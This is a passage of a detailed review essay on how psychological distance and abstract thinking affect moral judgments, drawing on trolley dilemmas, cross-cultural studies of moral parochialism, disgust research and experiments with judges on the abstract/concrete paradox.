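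A distant plan is not better just because it matches a person's values more closely. *Beware Far Values*, another post on Overcoming Bias, argues that if people strike roughly the right balance between values and practicalities in near choices, they must give values too much weight in distant ones, since there is no good reason for values to matter more later. Someone who thinks daily pressures distort near choices could reject the premise that people get those choices roughly right, and trust the distant plan more.

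### What people actually do

Intentions for next year cannot show whether people will act on their values when the time comes. In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues note that research has usually found weak to moderate relations between values and behaviour, and propose that the relations are stronger for values people consider very important. Lake, Sneddon and colleagues followed this up in *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, with between 2,333 and 3,135 Australian adults. Highly important values correlated more strongly than less important ones with behaviour one and two years later. Values therefore help predict what people will do next year, but the behaviour was no longer distant for the participants when Lake and colleagues measured it.

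Experiments on actual choices have had mixed results. *Manipulating the odds* describes work by Rixom and Mishra in which people in an abstract mindset behaved more honestly than people in a concrete one, but less honestly when dishonesty brought money to a charity. The proposed explanation is that honesty guided them in the first case and benevolence in the second. This is plausible, but it relies on an assumption about what people generally value. Unless researchers measure each participant's values, they can explain almost any change in honesty by naming a value that fits it.

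Concrete thinking can also help people act on a value. In *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (Maio, Hahn and colleagues, 2009), participants divided points more equally between members of arbitrary groups after thinking about a typical example of equality than after thinking about an unusual one or doing a task that only brought the value to mind. Maio and colleagues did not compare abstract and concrete mindsets, so their result doesn't directly contradict Torelli and Kaikati's. But it fits poorly with the idea that concrete details mainly distract people from their values, because a typical example helped more than the value alone.

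Karlstad University's *Imagine the future helps us live more in line with our values* (2026) reports a larger study, in which just over 1,000 people wrote about a day either far in the future or a few weeks away. Those who imagined the distant day then lived more in line with their values, according to Jonas Hjalmar Blom, a doctoral student in psychology at the university. Delayed burdens are a less obvious explanation here, because the finding concerns present behaviour rather than plans for next year. But these participants also felt more connected to their future selves, so the exercise may have worked by making the future feel closer.

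## Which principle distance favours: sacrificial dilemmas and intentions

Most of the acts in the earlier experiments involved one obvious principle that distance could strengthen, such as the taboo on incest or the value of helping others. A sacrificial dilemma, in which killing one person would save several others, involves two: "do not kill" and "save as many lives as possible". People who judge distant acts by principle could therefore follow either one. In several experiments, distance or weaker mental images made people more willing to accept the killing. But abstract thinking had the opposite effect when people had time to deliberate. In a study of murder, distance changed which of the killer's intentions mattered, while overall blame stayed about the same.

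### One formula, opposite verdicts

In the best-known dilemma, a runaway train will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Approving of the push because it saves more lives is a consequentialist, or utilitarian, judgment, while rejecting it because killing the man is wrong, whatever the benefit, is a deontological one.

The weighting formula can support either judgment, depending on what counts as the principle. Suppose the killing scores −5 and the rescue +5. If "do not kill" is the principle and the rescue is a circumstance, raising the principle's weight, w, from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the verdict from 0 to −3. If "save the most lives" is the principle and the killing is a detail of how that is done, the same change moves the verdict from 0 to +3.

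In construal level theory, purposes are high-level and means are low-level. The rescue is the purpose and the killing is the means, so distance should favour the rescue. However, *Judging near and distant virtue and vice* treats moral principles as the abstract part of a judgment, and the ban on killing is a moral principle, so distance should also favour the ban. Supporters of the theory could therefore claim either result as a success unless they commit to one reading in advance.

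### Choosing to kill from a distance

In *Psychological distance increases uncompromising consequentialism*, Aguilar, Brussino and Fernandez Dols (2013) argued for the first reading, on the grounds that abstract thinking makes goals more prominent and helps people ignore an action's immediate effects. In three experiments that manipulated distance in different ways, people made more consequentialist choices at greater distance, including choices to kill innocent victims for a valued end.

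Aguilar's doctoral thesis, *Antecedentes psicológicos del consecuencialismo intransigente* (2014), reports seven experiments that make this result look less like judgment by principle. In three, distance made participants more willing to choose sacrifices that might not work. In another three, participants were willing to support extreme acts that broke strong moral rules, such as killing loved ones, for the vague goal of restoring justice in the world. In the last, an abstract mindset made participants more certain that their decision was right and more satisfied with it.

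Someone who judged by consequences would consider the chance that a sacrifice will work. A sacrifice with a 90% chance of saving five people saves 4.5 lives on average, but one with a 15% chance saves only 0.75, fewer than the one life lost. Aguilar Barriga argues that distance makes people estimate both the harm and the chance of success less precisely. If so, distance draws people towards the goal without making them better at applying the principle of saving the most lives.

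Brustman and Horton (2022), in *Up Close & Personal*, tested all four kinds of distance at once. They rewrote four standard dilemmas, such as whether to throw an injured passenger out of an overloaded lifeboat, and randomly assigned 311 American participants to a near, far or original version. Participants rated how appropriate the killing was, from 0 (completely inappropriate) to 6 (completely appropriate).

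| Version | Main character | Setting | What happens without the killing | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | "I" | A couple of days from now, with vivid details | The boat "will sink" | 2.59 |
| Original | "You" | No date or place | The boat "will sink" | 3.23 |
| Far | "Someone" | Ten years from now, in distant waters, with few details | The boat "could sink" | 3.12 |

The killing was rated less appropriate in the near version than in the far or original version. The difference between near and far was about 0.27 standard deviations of the individual ratings. The killing was not rated significantly more appropriate in the far version than in the original (p = .54), but the data are still compatible with a small increase, perhaps up to 60% as large as the measured difference between near and far.

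Brustman and Horton suggest that the original dilemmas may already be so abstract that rewriting them could not make them feel more distant. The wording about likelihood could also have hidden an effect. If the boat only might sink, killing someone to keep it afloat does less good on average, so a careful consequentialist should approve of it less. So the far version may have made people more comfortable with killing while also giving them a weaker reason for it.

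The near version also adds a smoky fire, a narrow boat and a passenger who is "bleeding badly", and it makes the participant imagine being the killer. Any of these could lower the ratings even if abstraction had no effect. Research on the duty to help strangers faced a similar problem. *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation* (2013) reports five experiments in which physical distance had no effect of its own once it was separated from other differences between near and far victims, such as whether they belong to the helper's group.

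An exploratory comparison suggests that distance might favour different principles in different people. Democrats and Republicans gave almost identical ratings to the near and original versions, but in the far version Democrats rated the killing 3.39 and Republicans 2.47. However, only 68 Republicans took part across the three versions, and the tests of whether the effect of distance depended on party gave p values of .10 and .11. Brustman and Horton speculate that distance brought each group's values to mind. Alper argues more generally, in *Explaining the Complex Effect of Construal Level on Moral and Political Attitudes*, that differences in people's core values help explain why studies of abstraction have produced conflicting results.

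### Picturing the victim

Distance might also make sacrifice easier because people picture the victim less vividly. In *You See, the Ends Don't Justify the Means* (2012), Elinor Amit and Joshua Greene tested the role of imagery in moral judgment.

Greene's dual-process theory of moral judgment holds that quick emotional responses support rejecting killing, while slower, controlled reasoning supports saving more lives. The theory did not explain how written words trigger the emotion. In a radio report on KAZU (2012), Greene suggested that people picture the event described and then respond to the picture.

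In the first experiment, about 50 people did matching memory tasks with shapes and with words, then judged seven dilemmas. Those who did relatively better with shapes were less accepting of the killings (r = −0.37). The 95% interval is about −0.6 to −0.1, so the relation could be strong or quite weak. It held after Amit and Greene controlled for education, political views and belief in God, but people who think in pictures may differ from others in ways the study did not control for.

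The second experiment therefore interfered with people's imagery directly. Before answering some dilemmas, participants watched a rapid series of shapes and pressed a key whenever a shape matched the one two places earlier. This occupies the visual memory people would need to picture the scene. Before others, they did the same task with the names of the shapes, or waited.

Visual interference from the shapes task made the 40 participants more accepting of killing than the words task (p < .01) or waiting (p = .04) did. Amit and Greene analysed the logarithms of the ratings. If these are to base 10, the typical rating was about 3.5 out of 7 after the shapes, 3.0 after the words and 2.9 after waiting. If the shapes had merely distracted people, the words should have had the same effect, because the two tasks were equally difficult.

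People could still have pictured the five potential survivors as well as the victim. In the third experiment, 342 of 370 online participants said they had pictured the dilemma they read. They rated whom they had seen more vividly on a scale from 1 (the one victim) to 7 (the five others), with 4 meaning both equally. The average was 2.8 for the footbridge dilemma and 3.8 for a second dilemma, in which diverting a trolley saves five people but kills one as a side effect.

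Participants who pictured the victim more vividly were less accepting of the killing, but the correlation was only 0.18, and imagery explained only part of the difference between the dilemmas. People who reject a killing may also remember the victim more vividly because they have been thinking about him.

Even so, the experiments add to the earlier suggestion that vividness strengthens all moral reactions. Amit and Greene found that imagery favoured the case against the killing, because people mostly pictured the person they would have to harm. If they had pictured everything in the scene more clearly, imagery could have strengthened the case for the rescue just as much.

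### Abstract thinking with time to spare

Körner and Volk (2014), in *Concrete and abstract ways to deontology*, proposed that people can come to judge killing wrong in two ways. When people answer quickly or while distracted, thinking concretely helps them picture the situation more clearly and makes them react more emotionally. When they can deliberate, thinking abstractly draws their attention to moral principles, including the ban on killing.

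They tested this in three experiments that varied how abstractly people thought and how much capacity they had to reason. The first gave participants a short or long time to deliberate, and the other two used tasks that interfered with either reasoning or imagery. People with reduced capacity rejected sacrifice more often when they thought concretely, while people with enough capacity rejected it more often when they thought abstractly.

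If an experiment did not account for mental capacity, these opposite effects could cancel out, or only the effect favoured by its conditions could appear. This could explain some of the disagreement in the field. But the result is also hard to reconcile with Aguilar and colleagues' findings, unless their participants answered hastily, because on this account people who think abstractly and have time to reason should be less willing to kill.

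The proposal is more specific than the claim that distance strengthens principles, because it predicts when the effect should reverse. It still needs a large replication, given how few of the theory's studies held up in the audit described earlier. Researchers would also have to measure people's spare capacity in advance, so that they could not use it afterwards to explain whatever result they found.

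### The killer's aim and the killer's control

Jason Plaks and Jeffrey Robinson studied intention instead of sacrifice in *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions*. They separated two kinds of intent that usually occur together in a deliberate act. Distal intent is having the wider aim, such as killing someone, in mind during the act. Proximal intent is performing the physical act with awareness and control.

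In their first study, 149 students in Toronto read about Alex, who plans to tie up Linda and drown her. In one version, he carries out the plan. In another, he is thinking about killing her when she dies by accident while trying to escape. In a third, he deliberately pulls a rope, which kills her, but he is not thinking about killing her at that moment. In the last, he is not thinking about killing her and does not cause her death on purpose.

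Half the students read that this happened in Canada. The other half read that it happened in Russia, to people called Igor and Svetlana. Both groups saw the same photographs. Everyone answered four questions about responsibility, intention, blame and how negatively to judge the man. Plaks and Robinson averaged the answers on a scale from 0 to 6.

| What the man had at the moment of death | Canada | Russia | Change |
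|---|---|---|---|
| Aim and control | 5.65 | 5.72 | +0.07 |
| Aim only | 4.34 | 5.68 | +1.34 |
| Control only | 4.67 | 4.06 | −0.61 |
| Neither | 3.68 | 3.66 | −0.02 |
| Average of the four | 4.6 | 4.8 | +0.2 |

Distance did not reliably affect how harshly the students judged him overall (p = .31), but it changed what they counted against him. Having the aim in mind raised his rating from 3.87 to 5.70 in the distant condition, but only from 4.19 to 5.02 in the near one. Control over the act mattered more in the near condition, raising the rating by 1.14 points in Canada and by a statistically non-significant 0.24 in Russia.

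The average doesn't show this because each feature is present in half of the versions, so overall harshness depends on the sum of their effects. That sum is 0.83 + 1.14 = 1.97 points in Canada and 1.83 + 0.24 = 2.07 in Russia. Distance shifted about one point of weight from control to aim and left the total almost unchanged. A researcher who used only the clearest cases, where the man had both forms of intent or neither, would have found no effect of distance.

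A similar change may not show up in ratings of sacrifice. If distance increased people's concern about the killing and about the rescue by the same amount, their average approval would stay the same. To detect this, researchers would have to vary the number of people saved and the way the victim dies, then measure how strongly each affects the verdict.

The evidence for the shift in weight is moderate. Each version had fewer than 20 students, and the difference between the two effects of aim is about 1 point, with an interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.8. Russia also differs from Canada in ways other than distance, and students may have been more willing to suspect Igor than Alex.

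A later study makes that alternative more plausible. In *Observers' motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors' intent*, Staples and Plaks (2024) gave 397 people the story of Alex with a photograph of either a Black or a white man. Participants again judged the two versions similarly overall, but they judged the Black man more harshly when he had only the aim. Prejudice can therefore produce a similar pattern to distance.

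Staples and Plaks also describe an earlier study that avoids this problem by changing the date of the death. Participants gave more weight to the killer's aim than to his control when the death had happened 75 years ago rather than two weeks ago.

The second study by Plaks and Robinson measured construal level with the Behavior Identification Form (BIF). They asked 466 Americans to judge a footballer who scores a goal either as she intended or by luck. People with higher BIF scores gave her more praise when she aimed at the goal but scored off a defender (p = .002). In the other three versions, BIF scores made no difference.

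Generosity should have raised high scorers' praise in every version, so it probably doesn't explain the result, even though the abstract answers on the BIF tend to be more flattering and might appeal to generous people. The study therefore gives some support to a link between abstract thinking and attention to aims, although the overall test of that link was only marginally significant (p = .09) and the result for control did not recur.

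### Abstraction or weaker images

Both accounts of the dilemmas predict that distance makes killing easier to accept. According to the abstraction account, distance makes the rescue more prominent than the means. According to the imagery account, people picture a distant victim less clearly and so feel less horror. Either could explain the results of Aguilar and colleagues and the low ratings for the near version of the lifeboat dilemma.

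The interference experiment fits the imagery account more directly than the abstraction account, which can explain the result only by adding that pictures make thinking concrete. Amit and Greene cite some evidence for this addition from a study in which people sorted the items for a camping trip into fewer, broader groups when they saw the items' names instead of pictures. They present the two accounts as complementary and do not try to separate them.

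The abstraction account also depends on distance making people think more abstractly, but the 78-laboratory project found almost no such effect. The imagery account depends instead on distance weakening people's mental pictures, which the project did not measure.

The far version of the lifeboat dilemma is a problem for both. All four dilemmas that Brustman and Horton rewrote were also among the nine in the interference experiment, where blocking imagery made killing more acceptable. The original texts must therefore produce some images, which a more distant version could weaken. It may have failed to do so because participants in the far condition were told to imagine themselves watching someone else, which encourages them to form a picture.

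Distance may not simply weaken emotion either. *Construal Level Theory and Moral Judgments* describes a study by Agerström and colleagues in which people expected to feel more intense guilt and shame about events further in the future. This result makes it harder to defend a general claim that distance weakens moral emotion. The imagery account could still hold, because expected guilt is different from horror at a mental picture.

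Each account explains half of the result for Alex and Igor. A weaker mental picture of the scene should make physical control matter less, because control is something an observer can see, but it doesn't explain why the aim would matter more. Abstraction explains that part, because the aim is the purpose of the act.

The two accounts would differ in their predictions for a dilemma where the harm is hard to picture and the rescue is easy to picture, such as cutting a distant clinic's budget to save five children trapped in a well. If distance works through imagery, bringing the whole situation closer should make people more willing to save the children. If it works through abstraction, greater distance should still favour the rescue, because the rescue is the goal.

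Neither account explains why abstract thinkers with time to deliberate rejected sacrifice more often. Explaining that requires treating the ban on killing as an abstract principle, as Körner and Volk propose. Caviola (2020) reports results consistent with this proposal. In eight experiments with 2,310 people, participants mostly rejected a general rule of first rescuing people who contribute more to society, such as doctors before the unemployed. They were more willing to support a single decision to do so, even when the rule would have covered that case. If abstraction simply made good outcomes more prominent, participants should have supported the rule more than the single decision.

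## Wrongs far away and long ago, judged in seven societies

Nearly all the experiments described so far took place in large industrial countries, often with students. For *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) also interviewed farmers, hunters and fishers. In all seven societies, people judged wrongs such as theft and rape less bad if they had happened long ago or far away. Construal level theory seems to predict the opposite, but the stories included almost no excuses whose effect distance could weaken, and "long ago" and "another society" suggest different customs as well as distance.

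### Seven wrongs and three changes

The study included 237 adults. Five of the societies were small: the Tsimane' of Bolivia, the Shuar of Ecuador, villagers on Yasawa in Fiji, Karo Batak rice farmers in Indonesia and the Sursurunga of Melanesia. The other participants lived in Storozhnitsa, a village in western Ukraine, or in Californian cities.

Interviewers read seven short stories aloud in the local language. In five of them, a man steals a stranger's money, beats his wife without provocation, cheats a stranger in the market, spreads a false rumour that his rival is a thief, or rapes a woman he doesn't know. In another, a man hits and injures a friend who has hurt him by accident. In the last, a man starts a fight and bribes a witness to blame the other person, who is then punished.

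Participants rated each act by pointing to a mark on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it three more times, always in the same order: as if a local authority figure had said it was "not bad", as if it had happened in the distant past, and as if it had happened far away in another society. About 95% of the first ratings were "bad" or "extremely bad", and the researchers analysed only those cases.

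Distance in time and space softened judgments in all seven societies. An authority's approval softened them in four, and the other three showed weaker, non-significant trends in the same direction. The percentages below are calculated from a breakdown of the answers that Piazza and Sousa (2016) later published in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*.

| Society | People | Softened: authority approved | Softened: long ago | Softened: far away | No longer "bad": long ago | No longer "bad": far away |
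|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimane' | 30 | 31% | 41% | 33% | 23% | 16% |
| Shuar | 32 | 20% | 22% | 25% | 8% | 8% |
| Karo Batak | 34 | 30% | 33% | 37% | 9% | 9% |
| Storozhnitsa | 30 | 31% | 44% | 43% | 11% | 12% |
| Sursurunga | 30 | 17% | 19% | 18% | 3% | 2% |
| Yasawa | 49 | 25% | 25% | 27% | 14% | 17% |
| California | 32 | 19% | 19% | 20% | 10% | 11% |

In Fessler and colleagues' statistical analysis, the Ukrainian villagers changed their judgments most and the Yasawans least. Yet a larger percentage of judgments softened in Yasawa than in California. The rankings probably differ because the analysis also takes into account judgments that became harsher, which the percentages leave out.

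Gong and Medin had suggested that culture might explain why a later date made Israelis judge more harshly and Americans more mildly. For the wrongs in this study, culture affected how much distance softened people's judgments and which stories it softened most, but not whether distance made judgments milder or harsher overall. Distance made little difference to how the Shuar and the Ukrainians judged the story about cheating in the market, but that story was among those it affected most for the Yasawans, the Tsimane' and the Californians.

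### Condemnation as a local matter

Fessler and colleagues had predicted the softening from an evolutionary argument. Condemning someone is risky, because that person or their allies may retaliate. The benefits come mostly from people who know the critic. They may hesitate to wrong her, see her as a good partner, and have no reason to punish her for letting a wrong pass. A villager who denounces a thief in another country gains little of these benefits, and her neighbours may stop listening if she does it often. People should therefore have evolved weaker reactions to remote wrongs, though they need not find those wrongs acceptable. Fessler and colleagues call this moral parochialism.

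The argument also applies to authority, because condemnation helps the critic only if her neighbours share her standards, and local leaders often set those standards. The main exception is conflict between groups, when condemning outsiders can help one's own side.

The study was aimed mainly at a theory associated with the psychologist Elliot Turiel. According to this theory, adults think moral rules about harm, rights and justice apply everywhere and at all times, whatever an authority says. Construal level theory was a second rival.

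### Whether a softening minority is enough

Piazza and Sousa object that most judgments in every society did not soften, and that about nine in ten stayed on the "bad" side of the scale. They argue that a universal feature of human psychology should appear in most answers. They also doubt that moving from "extremely bad" to "bad" means much. Among the judgments that stayed on the bad side, 16% softened in this way and 10% hardened.

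Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, reply that their account never required anyone to approve of distant wrongs. They argue that the relevant measure is how many people soften their judgments compared with how many harden them. They report that, averaged across societies, softening was more than four times as common as hardening after an authority's approval, more than nine times as common for the distant past and more than 11 times as common for distant places. Piazza and Sousa's figures imply a lower ratio, with about 28% of judgments softening and 9% hardening across the three changes.

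The reply also compares the stories to rubber snakes. If a quarter of people everywhere feared rubber snakes but not frayed electrical cords, that would suggest an evolved fear of snakes, even though most people stayed calm. This is a fair answer to the demand that the softening appear in most people, but it doesn't show that concern for reputation causes it.

*Folk Moral Objectivism* supports Piazza and Sousa's view that people treat injustice as wrong everywhere. In its studies, people usually regarded a harmful act as objectively wrong if they saw it as unjust, but much less often if they did not. However, someone can believe that a robbery 300 years ago was just as wrong as one today and still be less troubled by it. A rating of how "bad" the act was may reflect either how wrong they think it was or how much it troubles them.

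A scale with only two grades of condemnation also makes small changes hard to see. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* (Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) used a nine-point scale, from 1 (extremely bad) to 9 (extremely good), with 69 people in Los Angeles and 52 in Seoul. The study left out the rape story and varied the order of the three changes.

| Version of the act | Los Angeles | Seoul |
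|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 2.01 |
| A local authority approves | 2.43 | 2.38 |
| Far away | 2.23 | 2.61 |
| Long ago | 2.31 | 2.64 |

All the differences from the original ratings were statistically reliable, but participants still rated the distant acts well on the bad side of the scale.

Some of the softening in both studies could come from people rating the same act inconsistently. People who start at "extremely bad" can only become milder, so even random changes would make the average milder. Neither study had people rate the original act twice, which would have measured this. But inconsistency is unlikely to explain all of the softening, because it should affect every version of a story about equally. In Seoul, distance in time and distance in space each softened judgments of all six stories, while an authority's approval made no reliable difference to three of them.

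### Wrongs without excuses

The taboo stories in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice* included many excuses that distance could weaken. Holbrook and colleagues say that the stories in the seven-society study gave the wrongdoers no motives that would make their acts seem less bad. For example, the man who beats his wife is venting his frustration over something he knows is not her fault. The closest thing to an excuse is that one man hits back after being injured by accident.

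Most of these stories contain no excuse, so the weighting formula predicts that distance will have little or no effect on the verdict. Fessler and colleagues were therefore testing a broader prediction than the theory supports. But the theory still has to explain why distance softened the verdicts. Giving more weight to principle could soften them if the details made an act look worse than the principle alone would, as the husband's motive might. That seems unlikely for a plain theft, and it cannot explain the effect of an authority's approval.

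Participants may also have imagined excuses that the stories left out, such as a famine that led to a theft long ago. Holbrook and colleagues think this cannot explain most of the softening. On another nine-point scale, people in Seoul attributed the acts to the situation much more than people in Los Angeles did (7.06 against 3.40), yet the two groups judged the original acts almost equally bad. Within each city, these attributions had no consistent relation to ratings of wrongness. However, participants explained only the original versions of the acts, so their answers cannot show whether they imagined excuses for the distant ones.

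### The past and other customs

The experiments on taboo acts compared tomorrow with next year, while the seven-society study compared the present with the distant past. People may still be able to prevent a wrong planned for next year, but not one committed centuries ago by someone now dead. Fessler and colleagues cite an experiment by Eugene Caruso with American students in which the relation between distance in time and severity of judgment seemed to reverse for past events. Milder judgments of the distant past are therefore compatible with harsher judgments of the distant future.

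The taboo studies also had each participant judge acts at only one date. In the seven societies, the same person judged each act four times in a row. This cancels out stable differences between people, such as how strict they are, but it also draws attention to what has changed. Participants may take the new date or place as a hint to change their answer, which would exaggerate the effect, or they may repeat their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide it.

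The largest difference may be that the distant past and faraway societies have their own customs, whereas "next year" suggests no change in customs. A Californian who thinks people once accepted wife-beating may judge a man who beat his wife then less harshly, because he broke no rule his neighbours recognised.

Fessler and colleagues admit that participants may have reported what people in the other time or place would think. They doubt that this explains the results, because people often believe that morals were better in the past, and because the amount of softening varied between stories. The second argument is weak because people could easily believe that customs differed more about wife-beating than about theft, which would also make softening vary.

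A better test would move the act to a distant town that participants know has the same laws and customs as their own. If moral parochialism is right, judgments should still soften, because condemning a stranger there brings little benefit at home. If customs explain the result, judgments should not soften.

### Misfortunes that befall people nearby

Dawtry, Callan and colleagues (2026), at the universities of Essex and Bath, kept customs out of the comparison and asked about victims instead of wrongdoers. In *Social Distancing From Innocent Victims by Spatial Distality*, they showed 200 British participants two circles, each with "You" at the centre. The initials AG were close to the centre of one circle, and RD were near the edge of the other. Participants were told that the initials represented other people's values, and they felt more similar to AG.

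Participants then read that an airline had lost both people's luggage and that each had spent their holiday money on replacements. Asked whose experience was more unfair, 64% chose the person placed nearer to them. In a second experiment, 200 participants read that a drunk driver had injured both people, and 79% said it was more unfair for the nearer person.

Dawtry and colleagues base their explanation on the idea that people want to believe the world is just. An undeserved misfortune threatens that belief more when it happens to someone in a person's own "world", so people may protect the belief by seeing victims as distant.

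These percentages make the effect look larger than it probably is, because participants could not answer that the events were equally unfair. In the luggage experiment, 95% chose one of the two middle options on an eight-point scale, which indicated the smallest difference they could express. The average was 4.64, barely above the midpoint of 4.5. Participants who saw no difference still had to choose, and the position of the initials was one of the few things that distinguished the two people.

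The experiments show that closeness can make an event seem more unfair when nothing else changes. This fits moral parochialism, but it is weak evidence of how people judge wrongdoers, since nobody in the luggage story clearly meant any harm. The experiments also don't test whether people put principles above excuses, because the events gave no reason to judge the two cases differently.

### Disgust at a distance

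Distance may also affect how much people's feelings influence their judgments. In *So Gross and Yet so Far Away*, van Dijke, van Houwelingen and colleagues (2017) argue that disgust evolved to protect people from disease, and that strangers were more likely than family to carry unfamiliar germs. They therefore expected disgust to matter more in judgments of distant wrongs. Across four online experiments, 1,610 people imagined wrongs happening very close to them or very far away, in time or space.

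Two of the experiments measured how easily people feel disgust, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first, people who scored one point higher judged deception, harm and similar wrongs 1.04 points more harshly (out of 7) when the acts were distant and 0.32 points more harshly when they were near. In a larger repeat with 612 people, the figures were 0.64 and 0.35. The paper's text swaps the last two figures, but its regression table gives them in the order used here.

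In the other two experiments, some participants wrote about a disgusting experience and others looked at a landscape. In the smaller one, writing about disgust made people judge distant violations of purity, such as sexual taboos, more harshly, but not near ones. In the larger one, with 603 people, this difference between near and distant acts was not statistically reliable. Across all four experiments, distance strengthened the influence of disgust only slightly (d = 0.14 for violations of purity and 0.18 for other wrongs).

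The experiments also show the overall effect of distance when each person judges acts at only one distance. The reported effects average about d = −0.05, with an interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.05, where negative values mean milder judgments of distant acts. This is much weaker evidence of softening than in the seven-society study. However, participants could imagine "far" as the past, the future or another country, so opposite effects of past and future could have cancelled out.

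In the first experiment, distance made people who rarely felt disgust judge wrongs other than purity violations more mildly, and made people who were easily disgusted judge them more harshly. Van Dijke and colleagues state the reverse of this result in their closing discussion. They suggest that differences between samples in how easily people feel disgust could explain some of the conflicting findings about taboo acts. This is possible, but the pooled effects are too small to explain most of the difference between the Israeli and American results.

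The link may not be specific to disgust either. *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* reports that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts moral judgments, and that people who are easily disgusted make more extreme judgments about non-moral matters, such as aesthetics. Van Dijke and colleagues partly addressed this by measuring anger and fear, and found that neither mattered more for distant wrongs. Causing disgust isolates it better than measuring it, but the larger of the two experiments that did so found no reliable difference between near and distant acts.

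## Judges and lay people asked about a rule and about a case

The experiments described so far mostly changed how distant an act was, or how people were thinking when they judged it. Other researchers ask some people what should happen in general and others what should happen in one particular case. The two groups often give answers that seem to contradict each other, and legal training does not clearly prevent this. But much of the evidence on judges depends on a few cases, and in the largest study a single case accounts for most of the effect. Some of the differences are not contradictions, because the particular case includes facts that the general question leaves out.

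### Responsibility in Universe A

In the best-known demonstration, the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe (2007) asked people to imagine Universe A, where everything that happens is completely caused by what happened before it. If John has French fries for lunch there, earlier events made his decision inevitable.

Some participants were then asked whether a person in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions. Almeida and Struchiner (2025) report in *Paradoxo do abstrato e do concreto* ("The abstract/concrete paradox") that 86% said no. Other participants read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and is attracted to his secretary. He decides that he can be with her only if he kills his wife and three children, so he sets up a device in the basement that burns down the house while he is away. Of this group, 72% said that Bill was fully morally responsible.

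If nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible, Bill can't be either. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But 14% said that a person in Universe A can be fully responsible, while 72% said that Bill is. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 58% of people would have answered differently depending on the version they saw. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong named this kind of result the abstract/concrete paradox.

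Here the conflict is real, because the general question is whether full responsibility is possible at all, and one fully responsible person would show that it is. Legal and moral rules usually have unstated exceptions, so someone who says that courts should enforce a deadline may not mean that they should enforce it against a person in a coma.

### Brazilian judges and a pupil called Maria

Struchiner, Almeida and Hannikainen (2020), in *Legal decision-making and the abstract/concrete paradox*, tested whether the wording of a question also affects legal decisions. Legal formalists hold that clear rules constrain judges, who often have to accept results they consider unjust. Since the rules seldom mention how detailed the description of a case is, the detail should not matter. Legal realists, by contrast, think that judges first decide what seems right and then find a legal justification,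 so anything that influences moral judgment should influence rulings too.

In the first experiment, 197 people judged four cases, three about a clear rule and one about the principle of human dignity. Ninety of them had law degrees and 36 were law students. Each person saw all four cases at one of three levels of detail.

One case was about a Brazilian law that requires a school-leaving certificate for admission to university. In the general version, the question was whether judges should make universities admit people without one. The intermediate version described a pupil in her second year of upper secondary school who had passed the national exam used for admission. In the concrete version, the pupil was Maria, who attended a named state school in Rio de Janeiro and had won a place to study law.

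Almeida and Struchiner report that participants answered the concrete versions differently from the general and intermediate ones. The difference between those two was not statistically reliable. Wording affected the cases about rules as well as the one about dignity. In another experiment, 44 federal judges with an average of 20 years' experience also decided the general and concrete versions differently.

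The concrete version says that Maria wants to avoid the strain of taking a competitive exam again, a reason to admit her that the intermediate version doesn't mention. A participant who sided with Maria may have been responding to this reason instead of to her name. This complicates the comparison between the two versions, which otherwise looks like the cleanest test because the legal problem seems to stay the same. Almeida and Struchiner acknowledge in a footnote that someone could regard Maria's situation as exceptional.

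### Judges known for following the letter of the law

Brazilian judges may be unusually willing to depart from the text of a rule, so the result might not apply elsewhere. In *Do Formalist Judges Abide By Their Abstract Principles?*, Bystranowski and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in Poland, where judges have a reputation for formalism.

They first checked that reputation by asking 133 law graduates, most of them law professors, to compare judges in their own country with foreign judges. One statement the graduates rated was that judges follow the literal meaning of a rule even when they disagree with the result. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "as frequently as foreign judges", the Polish experts rated their judges' formalism at 4.67 on average, and the Brazilian experts rated theirs at 3.00.

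In the main study, 72 Polish judges, 183 law students and 86 undergraduates in other subjects judged adapted versions of the four cases. Participants favoured intervention, which usually meant overturning an official decision, for 36% of the general questions, 44% of the cases without names and 48% of the cases with names.

The effect of wording did not depend reliably on legal training (p = .70) or on country (p = .63). Law students were the strictest group, favouring intervention 39% of the time, compared with 48% for judges and 47% for the other undergraduates. Bystranowski and colleagues suggest that law students have the rules of interpretation fresh in their minds, while judges learn to use discretion.

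The evidence is weaker for judges alone. Polish judges favoured intervention more often in the cases without names than in the general questions (p = .035), but the difference between the general questions and the cases with names was not significant (p = .10). Only about 24 judges saw each wording, so a comparison between Polish and Brazilian professionals could easily miss a difference of 15 or 20 percentage points in the size of the effect. The Bayes factor for this comparison favours no difference by less than 5 to 1, compared with about 50 to 1 with all participants included.

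The study also cannot show whether a judge's stated approach to interpretation predicts that judge's rulings, because the researchers asked experts about each country's judges as a group, not the judges about themselves. A strict judge in Brazil and a flexible one in Poland would both count as typical of their country. To test this, researchers could ask each judge to rate the same statements about their own practice, then check whether those who claim to follow the text are less affected by wording.

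The judges also lacked their usual incentives. In court, a judge might follow the text to avoid being overturned by a higher court, but no court reviews answers to a questionnaire. Most of the Polish judges specialised in civil or criminal law, whereas all four cases concerned administrative law.

The Polish study is the closest thing to a replication of the Brazilian one, but all three of the Brazilian study's authors also worked on it. As of early October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication.

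### One case behind most of the Polish effect

The fourth Polish case was based on a complaint to the UN Human Rights Committee, *Wackenheim v. France* (2002). The general question was whether public authorities should restrict choices by which people harm themselves or their honour without infringing anyone else's rights. In the concrete version, Grzegorz, a man with dwarfism, willingly takes part in contests in a Kraków bar where customers compete to throw him. He is paid, and protective equipment is used. The city council bans the contests as humiliating, and Grzegorz asks a court to annul the ban.

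The other cases were about a pupil without a school certificate, a candidate whom the police rejected because her degree was in the wrong subject, and a patient who wanted the state to pay for an unlisted medicine. The averages in the table are calculated from the shares that Bystranowski and colleagues report for all participants.

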